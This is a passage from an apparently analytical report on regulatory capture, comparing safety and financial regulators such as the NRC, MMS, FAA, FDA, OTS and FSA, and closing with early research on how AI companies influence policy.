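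The NRC has become faster. POWER's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026) lists what the agency said it had achieved after a year, including a construction permit for TerraPower's advanced reactor in Wyoming and the renewal of one plant's licence in less than 12 months. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that the NRC could meet its deadlines because applications were mostly arriving one at a time (EIN Presswire, *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*). ProPublica reported that over 400 people had left the agency since Trump took office, and that it had hired nearly 60 in his first year, down from nearly 350 the year before.

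The NRC also plans to check plants less. *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* (Nilsen, 2026) reports a proposal to cut annual inspection hours by 40%, though the inspectors stationed at each plant would stay. In July 2026 the NRC proposed dropping a principle that had kept people's exposure to radiation to a minimum for 50 years (McDermott, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*). In November it published a rule that would narrow the work of the expert committee whose warning the AEC had overridden in 1956. The committee would no longer automatically review applications to renew a plant's licence. The rule would take effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections first (The Vanguard USA, *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum*, 2026).

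Some of the new rules are already final. One lets companies reuse safety data from reactors that the Energy and Defense departments have tested. Critics feared that the NRC would rely on those departments' judgment, but the agency promised to keep doing its own reviews, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Nobody can yet tell whether these changes have made reactors more dangerous, because serious accidents are so rare that even a worse regulator could easily go ten years without one.

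### The Minerals Management Service

The US Department of the Interior created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in 1982 because an older agency had neglected to collect royalties from oil and gas companies. *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian* points out the irony that the new agency again buried royalty collection among other duties. The MMS leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the proceeds and inspected the rigs for safety. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* quotes the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster, which found that the MMS had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" that conflicted with its duty to make drilling safe.

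Oil companies took advantage of the weakness of the Minerals Management Service (MMS). In the early 1990s the agency considered requiring every operator to have a systematic safety management plan. The companies preferred a voluntary programme, and the MMS did not make the plans compulsory until after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. Individual officials also had conflicts of interest. The Interior Department's inspector general reported in 2010 that one MMS inspector had inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job with it.

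On 20 April 2010, gas from BP's Macondo well exploded on the Deepwater Horizon rig, killing eleven men. Almost five million barrels of oil escaped into the Gulf of Mexico. Days before the explosion, the Minerals Management Service (MMS) had taken less than 90 minutes to approve BP's plan for temporarily closing the well. The agency had no rule requiring the pressure test that the crew misread. According to Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010), the MMS had at most five employees in Houston to oversee BP's efforts during the spill, and one compared the job to standing in a hurricane.

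According to Rusch's *Deepwater Horizon Commission Issues Report*, the commission traced the immediate causes to mistakes by BP and two contractors. It found that the government failed to catch these mistakes partly because it lacked expertise and partly because the agency had an interest in revenue. Bob Graham, the commission's co-chairman, said the companies had "consistently outmatched" the regulators. With the same staff, MMS might have approved the same procedure just as quickly even if it had earned nothing from oil. But the two problems may share a cause, since a government that profits from drilling has less reason to pay for people who might slow it down.

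A comparison between countries somewhat supports the view that conflicting duties mattered. The commission found that from 2004 to 2009, offshore workers in American waters were more than four times as likely to die per hour worked as those in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. Britain had taken offshore safety away from its energy department after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, and Norway had also created a separate safety authority. But both countries' safety rules also differed from America's, so the separation may not explain the whole gap.

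The Interior Department moved revenue collection to another office in 2010 and split leasing from safety in 2011. In 2016, the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that the new safety bureau still had long-standing weaknesses in how it investigated accidents and enforced the rules. The bureau also still answered to the president. It issued stricter well-control rules in 2016, then relaxed some of them in 2019 under a new president who wanted more drilling.

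### Japan's nuclear regulators

Until 2012 Japan's main nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between promotion and safety posts during their careers, so a safety official who was strict with the power companies might antagonize his next boss.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and a tsunami then flooded most of its emergency generators. Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. Japan's parliament set up its own commission of inquiry, which interviewed 1,167 people. Its chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster".

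The commission found that the regulators and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. The regulators did not make TEPCO act. In the 1990s, a government safety body decided that plants did not need to prepare for a long loss of power and asked the power companies to write the justification. The commission also described how the companies had lobbied through their trade federation to weaken or delay new safety rules, because the rules might have forced them to close plants or strengthened lawsuits against them.

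This meets Carpenter and Moss's requirement that the industry act intentionally better than the AEC's conduct does. But the regulator's position inside the ministry cannot fully explain the disaster. The Onagawa plant had the same regulator and was closer to the earthquake's epicentre, yet it survived because its owner had built it on higher ground. The weak regulator left safety to the companies, and Onagawa's owner was more careful.

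In September 2012 Japan replaced the agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, whose five commissioners decide independently of ministers. Under the new law, staff who come from ministries that promote nuclear power generally cannot go back to them. The authority has been stricter than the agency was, and only 14 reactors had restarted by the end of 2024. That year it formally refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because of a possible active fault beneath it.

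In 2023 Japan's government wanted to let reactors run for more than 60 years by not counting time they had spent shut down. The Nuclear Regulation Authority agreed by four votes to one. The dissenting commissioner, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, said the change did nothing for safety. The majority argued that how long a country uses its reactors is a question of energy policy, and that the authority would still inspect old ones. They may have sincerely held that view, but it also spared them a confrontation with the government.

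### The Federal Aviation Administration and Boeing

A 1958 law required the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to encourage civil aviation as well as keep it safe. In May 1996 a fire brought down a plane flown by ValuJet, a fast-growing budget airline, and killed 110 people in Florida. Three months earlier, some of the FAA's own staff had suggested making the airline prove again that it was fit to fly. After the crash, officials assured the public that ValuJet was safe, but they grounded it the following month. That autumn Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation.

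The members of Congress who negotiated the final text of the 1996 amendment wrote that they wanted to correct a public perception and did not expect the FAA to change its organisation or its work. A neighbouring section of the law still required the FAA's head to encourage the development of civil aeronautics, and for some years the agency called airlines its customers. In 2007 an FAA supervisor let Southwest Airlines keep flying planes that had missed compulsory inspections for cracks, and the inspectors who had objected took the matter to Congress. The history of the FAA after 1996 is therefore a poor test of what would happen if an agency really stopped promoting its industry.

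The FAA's certification of the Boeing 737 MAX is evidence of how a regulator can depend on a firm's expertise. The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees carry out some of its checks on new aircraft. By the time Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees worked in a unit that did these checks, supervised by an FAA office of just over 40 people. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the FAA at first delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to this unit, and by late 2016 had delegated 79 of 91.

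Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down. In 2016 engineers changed it so it also worked at low speeds and could move the tail's control surface about four times as far. MCAS relied on a single sensor. On 29 October 2018 a faulty reading triggered it on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and on 10 March 2019 the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The two crashes killed 346 people.

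An international team of aviation regulators found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. This was partly because Boeing had misled it. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, although a jury later acquitted the one who stood trial. A House committee also found that many of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA felt caught between their two roles. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents had noticed what they thought might be undue pressure.

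The FAA knew about some of the risks it accepted. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. The FAA let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a solution. The House committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected. Those managers could still have overruled a larger staff, even though its advice would have been better.

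An advisory committee appointed by the Transportation Department defended delegation in January 2020. It thought the system had helped make flying very safe and found no reason to believe the FAA would have done better by checking everything itself. The safety record supports the first claim, since American airlines had had only one accident death in almost a decade when the MAX crashed abroad. The FAA's acting head also told senators that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. But neither point shows that Boeing's staff should have checked a change that Boeing had a strong commercial reason to play down.

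In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the people who act for it at manufacturers, and made it illegal for companies to interfere with their work. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts. The FAA's head, Mike Whitaker, admitted that the agency had relied too much on checking paperwork. He put more inspectors in Boeing's factories and limited production. By October 2025 the FAA had raised the limit and let Boeing resume some of the final checks on its own planes. The agency had shown that it could take work back, but it could not do without Boeing's help for long. An AI regulator could find it even harder to work without companies' help, since it would begin with far fewer experienced engineers than the FAA.

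### The Food and Drug Administration

In September 1960 the Merrell company asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to let it sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Under the law at the time, Merrell could sell the drug after 60 days unless the FDA found fault with the application. The FDA gave the file to Frances Kelsey, who had been in her job for about a month. She found the evidence of safety too thin and kept asking for more, although the company contacted her and her superiors about 50 times to complain or press for a decision. In November 1961 a German manufacturer withdrew the drug because it caused severe birth defects. It harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide but fewer than 20 in the United States, where Merrell had given it to doctors as an experimental treatment.

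The FDA had no duty to help drug companies grow, which may have made it easier to refuse their applications. Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Power* that Kelsey did not act alone. Her colleagues had been demanding better evidence from companies for years, and her superiors supported her. In 1962, Congress required companies to prove that a drug works and ended automatic approval. Carpenter traces the FDA's authority to its reputation, and after 1962 that authority depended on the agency staying vigilant.

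The FDA was not disinterested, since approving a dangerous drug would hurt its reputation more than delaying a useful one. Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the 1962 law requiring proof of a drug's effectiveness had more than halved the number of new drugs, with little improvement in their quality. Other researchers have replied that the number was already falling, and that it also fell in countries without such a law. Still, in the 1980s people with AIDS had good reason to protest that the FDA's caution was keeping treatments from them.

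A lack of money was one cause of the delays. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies for reviewing applications, and in return the agency promised to meet deadlines. By the early 2020s fees paid for about two-thirds of its work on human drugs. A company pays whether or not the FDA approves its drug, and cannot take the application to a rival American agency, so the fee gives the FDA less reason to be lenient than the Office of Thrift Supervision had. But Congress must renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its performance targets with the industry.

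The Government Accountability Office found that the FDA's typical time to approve an ordinary new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001. The share of drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons rose only slightly, from 3.1% to 3.5%. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster approval had saved at least 140,000 years of life, while at most 56,000 had been lost to unsafe drugs. Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported the same year that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA researchers disputed some of their data, and after corrections the finding was weaker but still held.

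Both results could be right, because the average patient can gain from speed even if officials hurry some decisions. The evidence about deadlines does not show that companies bought approvals with their fees, since officials might rush just as much to meet a deadline if taxpayers paid for the reviews.

### The Civil Aeronautics Board

The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) decided which routes U.S. airlines could fly and what fares they could charge. The 1938 law that created the board required it to promote aviation as well as regulate it, and for decades the board protected established airlines from new competitors. Huntington or Stigler would have expected the board to keep defending this system.

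In 1975 a Senate subcommittee under Edward Kennedy held hearings on the Civil Aeronautics Board. The hearings showed that flights within California, which the board did not control, cost less than half as much as flights of similar length in the north-east. That summer a group of the board's own staff recommended giving up control of routes and fares. President Carter appointed the economist Alfred Kahn as chairman in 1977, and Kahn allowed discounts and opened routes to competition before Congress acted. Most large airlines opposed him, although United came to support deregulation. Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in October 1978, and the board closed at the beginning of 1985.

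Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk argue in *The Politics of Deregulation* (1985) that economic ideas mattered more here than capture theory allows. Economists had agreed for years that the rules raised fares, and politicians found they could win public support by acting on this. Peltzman's explanation, that airlines no longer gained much from regulation, is hard to reconcile with how strongly most of them fought to keep it. Officials also gave up powers that had made their agency important, so self-interest cannot have determined everything they did.

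The CAB also complicates the case for protecting regulators from politicians. Kahn could change the board so quickly because a president had used his influence over appointments to choose someone who would free it from the industry it regulated. Trump used his power of dismissal at the NRC to bring the agency closer to his own policy. A legal rule that prevented this use of dismissal might also make it harder for a president to free an agency from an industry.

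### How much case histories can show

Inquiries usually begin after something has gone wrong. Finding that nine out of ten agencies with a major disaster had a dual mandate would mean little if nine out of ten agencies without a disaster had one too. Comparisons like the one between American and European oil rigs are more useful because they include places where the regulator may have succeeded.

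Investigators also know the outcome when they judge a regulator's decisions. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. Those told the outcome rated it as more likely than other readers did, even when he asked them to answer as if they had not known it. An official at the MMS had many applications to approve, and most of the wells did not explode, so a warning that looks obvious in an inquiry's report may have been one of hundreds the official received.

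Inquiries can partly avoid this problem by relying on what people wrote at the time. Vance explained his reasons for approving the reactor ten years before any of its fuel melted, and the FAA made its estimate of 15 crashes before the second crash. These records show what officials knew and wanted when they decided, but not how many disasters a different agency would have prevented.

Good regulation is also much harder to see than bad regulation. Walker and Wellock note that disputes over the AEC's failures obscured the safety requirements its staff had imposed against the industry's wishes. An NRC employee told Nilsen that inspectors had found significant safety problems that the plants had missed. If a company repairs such a problem in time, there is no accident to investigate. Even Kelsey would probably be unknown if thalidomide had turned out to be harmless.

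## One regulator compared with several

After Deepwater Horizon and Fukushima, the United States and Japan moved safety regulation out of agencies that also promoted an industry or earned money from it. Each industry still had one main safety regulator. A government could also have several regulators oversee the same firms. Some scholars expect this to make capture harder and to catch mistakes that one regulator would miss. Others expect regulators to compete for firms by being lenient, or to neglect a problem because each thinks another is handling it. Banking provides the best evidence, since countries have tried both arrangements and some have switched.

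### Redundancy and competition

The political scientist Martin Landau defended duplication in "Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap" (1969). The paper begins with a pilot who landed safely despite a rudder problem because he could steer with other parts of the plane. Landau thought reformers were wrong to treat all overlap between agencies as waste, because an organisation with the bare minimum of parts could not detect its own errors.

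As in Laffont's example of projects that need two approvals, a second regulator only catches most of what the first misses if their mistakes are unrelated. If both rely on the same figures from the firm, they tend to miss the same faults, and the second regulator may add almost nothing.

Unlike backup rudders, people may work less hard when others are doing the same job. Scott Sagan argued in "The Problem of Redundancy Problem" (2004) that extra guards can make a nuclear site less secure for this reason. In *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, Ting (2003) modelled agencies that choose how hard to work and have their own policy aims. In his model, duplication can help a government whose agencies all disagree with it. But if one agency already shares the government's aims, adding others can make the result worse, since each has a reason to leave the work to the others.

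Arthur Burns, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, complained in 1974 that American bank regulators were engaged in "competition in laxity". A bank might have a good reason to switch supervisors, such as leaving a slow or incompetent one for a better one that is just as strict. But Marcelo Rezende found in "The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings" (2014) that banks that switched got better ratings from their new supervisors than similar banks did. They also failed more often than other banks with the same ratings, which suggests the new supervisors had been too generous.

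Landau and Burns could both be right, because they had different arrangements in mind. A bank can escape the stricter of two supervisors if it may choose between them, but not if it must satisfy both.

### The Office of Thrift Supervision

Congress created the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) in 1989, after hundreds of savings banks, or thrifts, had failed. The OTS was part of the Treasury but depended on fees paid by the thrifts it supervised, and a thrift that disliked it could convert to another kind of charter. *Insulating Agencies* (Barkow, 2010) points out that converting had little effect on a bank's business plans, so banks could choose the regulator they preferred. Barkow describes how the OTS and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, competed for fees by overriding state consumer-protection laws. In March 2007 the mortgage lender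 Countrywide moved to the OTS.

Washington Mutual was the largest thrift under the OTS, with more than $300 billion in assets, and provided 12–15% of the agency's income. A Senate subcommittee subpoenaed the bank's and the regulators' records and interviewed more than two dozen people for *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011). It found that OTS examiners had repeatedly identified serious problems with the bank's lending, appraisals and risk management from 2004 to 2008. The bank promised to correct them but did not, and the OTS took no enforcement action until the bank was losing billions of dollars.

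Examiners at the Office of Thrift Supervision found problems at Washington Mutual, but their superiors did not act on them. The agency's director, John Reich, called the bank his "largest constituent" in an email. One examiner said colleagues mocked him as "the housing 'bubble' boy" for his gloomy predictions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators did little to halt reckless practices at WaMu*.

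Washington Mutual had a second overseer, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which had a strong reason to be strict because it insured the bank's $188 billion of deposits. But under an agreement between the agencies, the FDIC could conduct its own examination only if it first showed that the bank posed a heightened risk. The OTS sometimes refused to let FDIC staff review loan files. In 2008 the FDIC wanted to lower the bank's rating, and the OTS resisted until a week before the government closed the bank on 25 September, in the largest bank failure in American history.

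Baxter, a law professor, finds it implausible that any one group could capture all the financial regulators. He may be right, but Washington Mutual did not need to capture the FDIC, because the Office of Thrift Supervision, which collected fees from the bank, could obstruct the FDIC. The FDIC noticed the danger, as Landau would have predicted, but could do little about it without the other agency's cooperation.

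The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision* describes the agency's behaviour as regulatory capture. Carpenter and Moss would also want evidence that the thrifts caused that behaviour, since the fee system Congress designed could have produced much of the leniency by itself. But fees do not explain every failure. The government also had to rescue Citigroup, even though one of its supervisors, the Federal Reserve, charged nothing for examinations.

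Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) in 2011 and gave most of its work to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). The OCC also relies on fees for funding, and a national bank can still convert to a state charter, so the incentive to please banks is weaker but remains.

### Britain's Financial Services Authority

Britain had meanwhile done the opposite, merging the work of nine bodies into the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which gained its full powers in December 2001. The FSA was also funded by levies on firms, but a firm could not take its levy to another British regulator. However, the law required the FSA to consider the country's competitive position, because London was competing with New York and other cities for business.

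In September 2007 customers queued to withdraw their money from Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, in the first run on a British bank in well over a century. Internal auditors at the Financial Services Authority (FSA) found that its supervisors had kept no proper record of some important meetings and had allowed three years between full assessments. Responsibility for the bank had passed through three departments, two of which dealt mainly with insurers. A problem can therefore be missed between departments of one agency, much as it can between separate agencies.

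The FSA also faced pressure from politicians. In 2005 Prime Minister Tony Blair said that respectable companies saw it as "hugely inhibiting of efficient business". In its 2011 report on the collapse of the Royal Bank of Scotland, the FSA said that politicians had persistently urged it to regulate with a light touch. At one point the core team supervising the bank had the equivalent of fewer than five full-time staff. The FSA had a motive to blame politicians for its own mistakes, and it conceded that its staff had trusted markets and banks' managers too much. But no other regulator had the duty and the staff to challenge its view of an individual bank.

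In April 2013 Britain split the Financial Services Authority into two regulators. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, checks that banks and insurers are financially sound. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers and also checks the soundness of most smaller firms. Large banks answer to both and cannot choose between them. The split lets the FCA demand that a large bank compensate customers without also having to worry that the cost will weaken the bank.

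Dividing the FSA did not prevent neglect of smaller firms. London Capital & Finance, which the FCA alone supervised, collapsed in January 2019 after selling about £237 million of risky bonds to some 11,600 people. Elizabeth Gloster, a former appeal judge, found that the FCA had failed to act on repeated warnings, partly because its staff focused too narrowly on the activities that needed its permission. In 2023 Parliament gave both of the FSA's successors a secondary objective of helping the economy grow and compete. Britain's big banks have been safer since 2013, but international rules have also made them hold much more capital, so one cannot tell how much the division helped.

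Canada's experience is another reason not to blame the FSA's failures on its being a single regulator. One federal office supervised the country's large banks, and none of them failed in 2008.

### Supervision by the European Central Bank

Until 2014 each euro-area country supervised its own banks. A national supervisor might go easy on a large bank because it employed many people locally, bought the government's bonds or was a source of national pride. In November 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) began supervising about 120 of the largest banking groups, while national authorities continued to supervise the smaller ones directly. Each ECB team includes staff from the national authorities, but its leader usually comes from a different country than the bank.

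Before the ECB took over supervision, it and the national authorities checked the accounts of 130 banks. They found that the banks had overvalued their assets by €48 billion, and that 25 banks had too little capital to pass the accompanying stress test. These results suggest that some national supervisors had been lenient, though a new supervisor also has a reason to uncover old losses before anyone can blame it for them.

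Rainer Haselmann, Shikhar Singla and Vikrant Vig offered better evidence in "Supranational Supervision" (2022). They compared loans to the same companies from banks under the ECB and banks under national supervisors. Banks under the ECB had to hold more capital against these loans, so riskier customers cannot explain the difference. National supervisors had also treated larger banks more favourably, and the ECB removed this advantage.

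Stricter supervision had drawbacks. The three economists found that the risk models of banks under the ECB became less informative, which suggests that the central supervisor knew less about local conditions. Some of the riskiest lending moved to smaller banks that the ECB did not supervise directly. Companies that depended on the more strictly supervised banks invested less and employed fewer people. Some of the lost investment may have been unwise, so the study does not show whether the public gained overall.

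The ECB study provides little evidence on whether the number of regulators matters, since a large bank had one main supervisor both before and after the change. The new supervisor was further from the local interests that strict supervision would hurt. Distance from local interests could also explain why American state examiners were more lenient than federal ones when local unemployment was high.

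### Tripartism

Someone outside government can also watch a regulator. *Tripartism* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1991) proposes giving this job to a public-interest group, such as an environmental organisation or a trade union. The group would see all the regulator's information, join its negotiations with firms, and have the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) gives the example of workplace safety reforms in most Australian states, which allowed an elected union representative to accompany the inspector, attend the meeting at the end of the visit and receive the report.

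Their argument builds on a game by the political scientist John Scholz. A firm can either make a sincere effort to cut pollution or evade the rules. The regulator can either be flexible about technical violations or enforce every rule strictly. In Scholz's example, the results each year are:

| | Flexible regulator | Strict regulator |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm cooperates** | 100 tons removed, firm pays $2m | 125 tons removed, firm pays $4m |
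| **Firm evades** | 50 tons removed, firm pays $1m | 75 tons removed, firm pays $3m |

The firm saves $1 million by evading, and the regulator removes another 25 tons by enforcing strictly, regardless of what the other does. If they met only once, the firm would evade and the regulator would be strict, although both would prefer removing 100 tons at a cost of $2 million. If they meet repeatedly, the regulator can be flexible while the firm cooperates and strict when it evades, so a firm that expects many more meetings will do better by cooperating.

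However, repeated meetings also give the firm time to win the regulator over. Ayres and Braithwaite treat capture as the regulator's coming to count the firm's gains as partly its own. To illustrate, score each side's outcomes in the table from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). When the firm evades, a flexible regulator scores 1 and the firm 4, while strict enforcement gives each of them 2. A regulator that gives the firm's score a weight of *w*, and its own a weight of 1 − *w*, prefers to stay flexible if

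(1 − *w*) × 1 + *w* × 4 > 2,

which is true when *w* is more than one third. The firm can then evade every year without punishment.

Some sympathy for the firm is useful. A regulator that ignores costs may insist that a firm also install the expensive equipment in the rulebook, even after the firm has cut its pollution in a new way. Ayres and Braithwaite call it "efficient capture" when lobbying prevents this, though a regulator that avoids pointless costs is still serving the public.

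If a public-interest group can also prosecute, a firm that wants to evade the rules must win over both the regulator and the group. With five such groups, it must win over six bodies. If a group's leaders are won over, its members can replace them or start a rival group. The arrangement helps most when the regulator would otherwise overlook evasion and the groups have enough information to recognise it and enough money to act.

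A group will make little difference if it has legal rights but no expertise, funds or active members, or if the firm has won it over too. It does harm if it prosecutes cooperating firms, because they then lose their reason to cooperate. Its leaders may want a dramatic court case that attracts donations more than a quiet agreement that reduces pollution. Ayres and Braithwaite think this happens mainly when groups lack information and influence. A group that cannot tell whether a firm is evading will do best to demand strict enforcement every time.

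The evidence is thin, and Ayres and Braithwaite describe their case as purely theoretical. Scholz studied workplace safety in 34 American states and found that enforcement prevented fewer injuries where workers were more involved. But he measured involvement by the number of complaints workers filed, and poor enforcement may itself cause complaints. Filing a complaint is also very different from taking part in the negotiations.

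The critique *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* objects that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate the subtle ways interest groups exert influence. In the simplest version of their proposal, the state or a council of interest groups chooses which group joins negotiations between the regulator and the firm. If the state chooses, the government of the day could pick an ally, so the arrangement protects better against industry than against politicians. Sharing all the regulator's information with the chosen group would also be unsafe in some fields. For example, a regulator of AI developers might hold instructions for getting round a model's safeguards.

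### Industries that police themselves

Firms can also oversee one another through a self-regulatory organisation. The largest in American finance is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), formed in 2007 when two older bodies merged their regulatory work. It oversees more than 3,000 stockbroking firms and is funded mainly by their fees. Almost every firm that deals in securities with the public must belong to it, so FINRA has less reason than the OTS had to attract members by being lenient.

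The rules of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) require it to have more governors from outside the industry than from within it. FINRA can fine or expel a firm and bar a broker from the industry. Firms and brokers can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the Constitution limits the powers of private regulators. In 2021 FINRA ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million, FINRA's largest penalty. The SEC inspects FINRA and must approve most of its rules. But in 2012 the Government Accountability Office found that the SEC had paid little attention to FINRA's governance and executive pay.

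Bernard Madoff had two regulators, and neither uncovered his fraud before it collapsed in December 2008. FINRA and its predecessor had regularly examined his brokerage, and the SEC had received six substantial complaints about him over 16 years. FINRA had no authority over his investment-advice business, but a committee of its own board concluded that its examiners had missed chances to investigate further. Madoff had been chairman of the Nasdaq stock market, and his standing may have reassured both regulators. If so, their mistakes were not independent, and Landau's argument for a second regulator is much weaker.

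FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary records, so outsiders can check how the industry treats offenders. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used these records in "The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct" (2019) and found that about 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of those who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of these found another job in the industry within a year. FINRA therefore appears to leave many offenders in the business, although some cases were settled customer disputes that might not have justified a ban.

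American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other companies, inspect each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO relies on secrecy, showing the results to the companies' chief executives but not to the public. The grades also affect what a plant pays for insurance.

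Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) explains why competing nuclear companies took policing one another seriously. Another serious accident at any plant might have turned the public against all of them, so each company had a stake in the others' safety. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) was not disinterested, but its members' interest in safety was close to the public's. Brokers have less reason to police one another, because a fraud at one firm seldom threatens to close the rest.

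Even in the nuclear industry, peer pressure worked better with government backing. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a damning assessment, and the company's top executives left. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended partly on the threat of government action. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer after 1980, but the NRC had also tightened its rules, so the decline was not all due to INPO. INPO's inspectors and the NRC both missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse.

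The commission on Deepwater Horizon wanted the oil industry to set up a body like INPO. It warned against giving the job to the American Petroleum Institute, because the institute also lobbied for the industry. INPO leaves lobbying to a separate organisation.

### Protection other than secure tenure

Barkow argues that lawyers have focused too much on whether a president can dismiss an agency's head. The Consumer Product Safety Commission had several members who were protected from dismissal, yet it went decades without a budget increase. She looks for features that help an agency withstand pressure when the organised interests are all on one side.

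A source of money outside the yearly budget can protect an agency from both Congress and the president. If the money comes from fees on firms, the fees should be compulsory, and firms must not be able to avoid them by changing regulators. But independent funding does not help an agency whose head refuses the money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whose design Barkow examines, gets its money from the Federal Reserve without a vote in Congress. In February 2025 its acting director, whom President Trump had chosen, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter.

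Barkow would also set qualifications for an agency's leaders and limit the jobs they can take afterwards. Members of the board that oversees company auditors, for example, earn more than SEC commissioners and may not practise before the board for a year after leaving. Higher pay makes it easier to recruit people despite the restrictions. Both kinds of rule have modest effects, because a president can usually find a qualified person who shares his views, and a year is a short time to wait for a lucrative job.

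An agency also needs its own data and the freedom to publish them. Barkow lists the power to produce politically influential information among an agency's defences, along with advocates for the public inside the agency. Publishing test results makes it harder for a firm or a minister to have them quietly ignored. A legislature can weaken this protection. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, for example, must usually give a manufacturer notice and a chance to comment before publicly naming its product.

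Other agencies can offer competing expertise and can enforce the law when the first regulator does not. Barkow describes how the SEC failed to act against abusive trading in mutual funds, although the practices were well known. New York's attorney general brought a case under state law, and the SEC then acted. Unlike the FDIC at Washington Mutual, he could obtain evidence on his own authority and go to court without the other regulator's consent. He was not disinterested either, since an elected official can gain votes by prosecuting Wall Street, but he had little to gain from pleasing the firms.

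In *Agency Hygiene*, a reply to Barkow, Bagley (2010) observes that Barkow's proposals do little for an agency that an industry has already captured. Congress could redesign the agency, but that might take a very long time. It is therefore better to include the protections she proposes when creating an agency, before firms have an arrangement to defend.

How a regulator is set up probably matters more than how many regulators there are. One regulator with secure funding, its own data and a duty to publish could do better than three that depend on the same firm's figures. A second regulator is most useful when firms cannot choose between the two and when it can investigate and act alone. It should also answer to a different authority from the first. Since *Slaughter*, the President can dismiss the heads of almost all federal regulators, so adding another federal agency may make capture by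 industry harder but offers little protection against pressure from the President. A state attorney general offers more protection because the President cannot dismiss one.

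## How governments have overseen AI developers so far

No US law makes an agency responsible for frontier AI in the way the FDA is responsible for drugs. Several federal offices share the work, and in 2026 the government reorganized them every few months. Britain has a larger testing body, but it has no power to stop a release. The European Union has an office with real powers inside an institution that also promotes AI. Researchers were looking for regulatory capture in AI policy before any of these bodies had much of a record.

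### Research on capture in AI policy

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024. They spoke to congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, but to nobody who worked for a developer at the time. They showed each expert a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions officials discuss, came up in 15 interviews. Lobbying and similar advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and selective release of information in 9.

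Most of these experts did not think industry had captured American AI policy. They feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using rules to hold back competitors. One thought such barriers hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars. Kwak says some bank supervisors saw themselves as part of the industry they supervised, but none of the experts described AI regulators this way.

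Interviews like these can show how experts think influence works but not how often it succeeds, and a prepared list may have prompted some of the answers. The experts also named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal did in more than seven. With so little agreement about the public interest, even the first part of Carpenter and Moss's test is hard to meet in AI policy.

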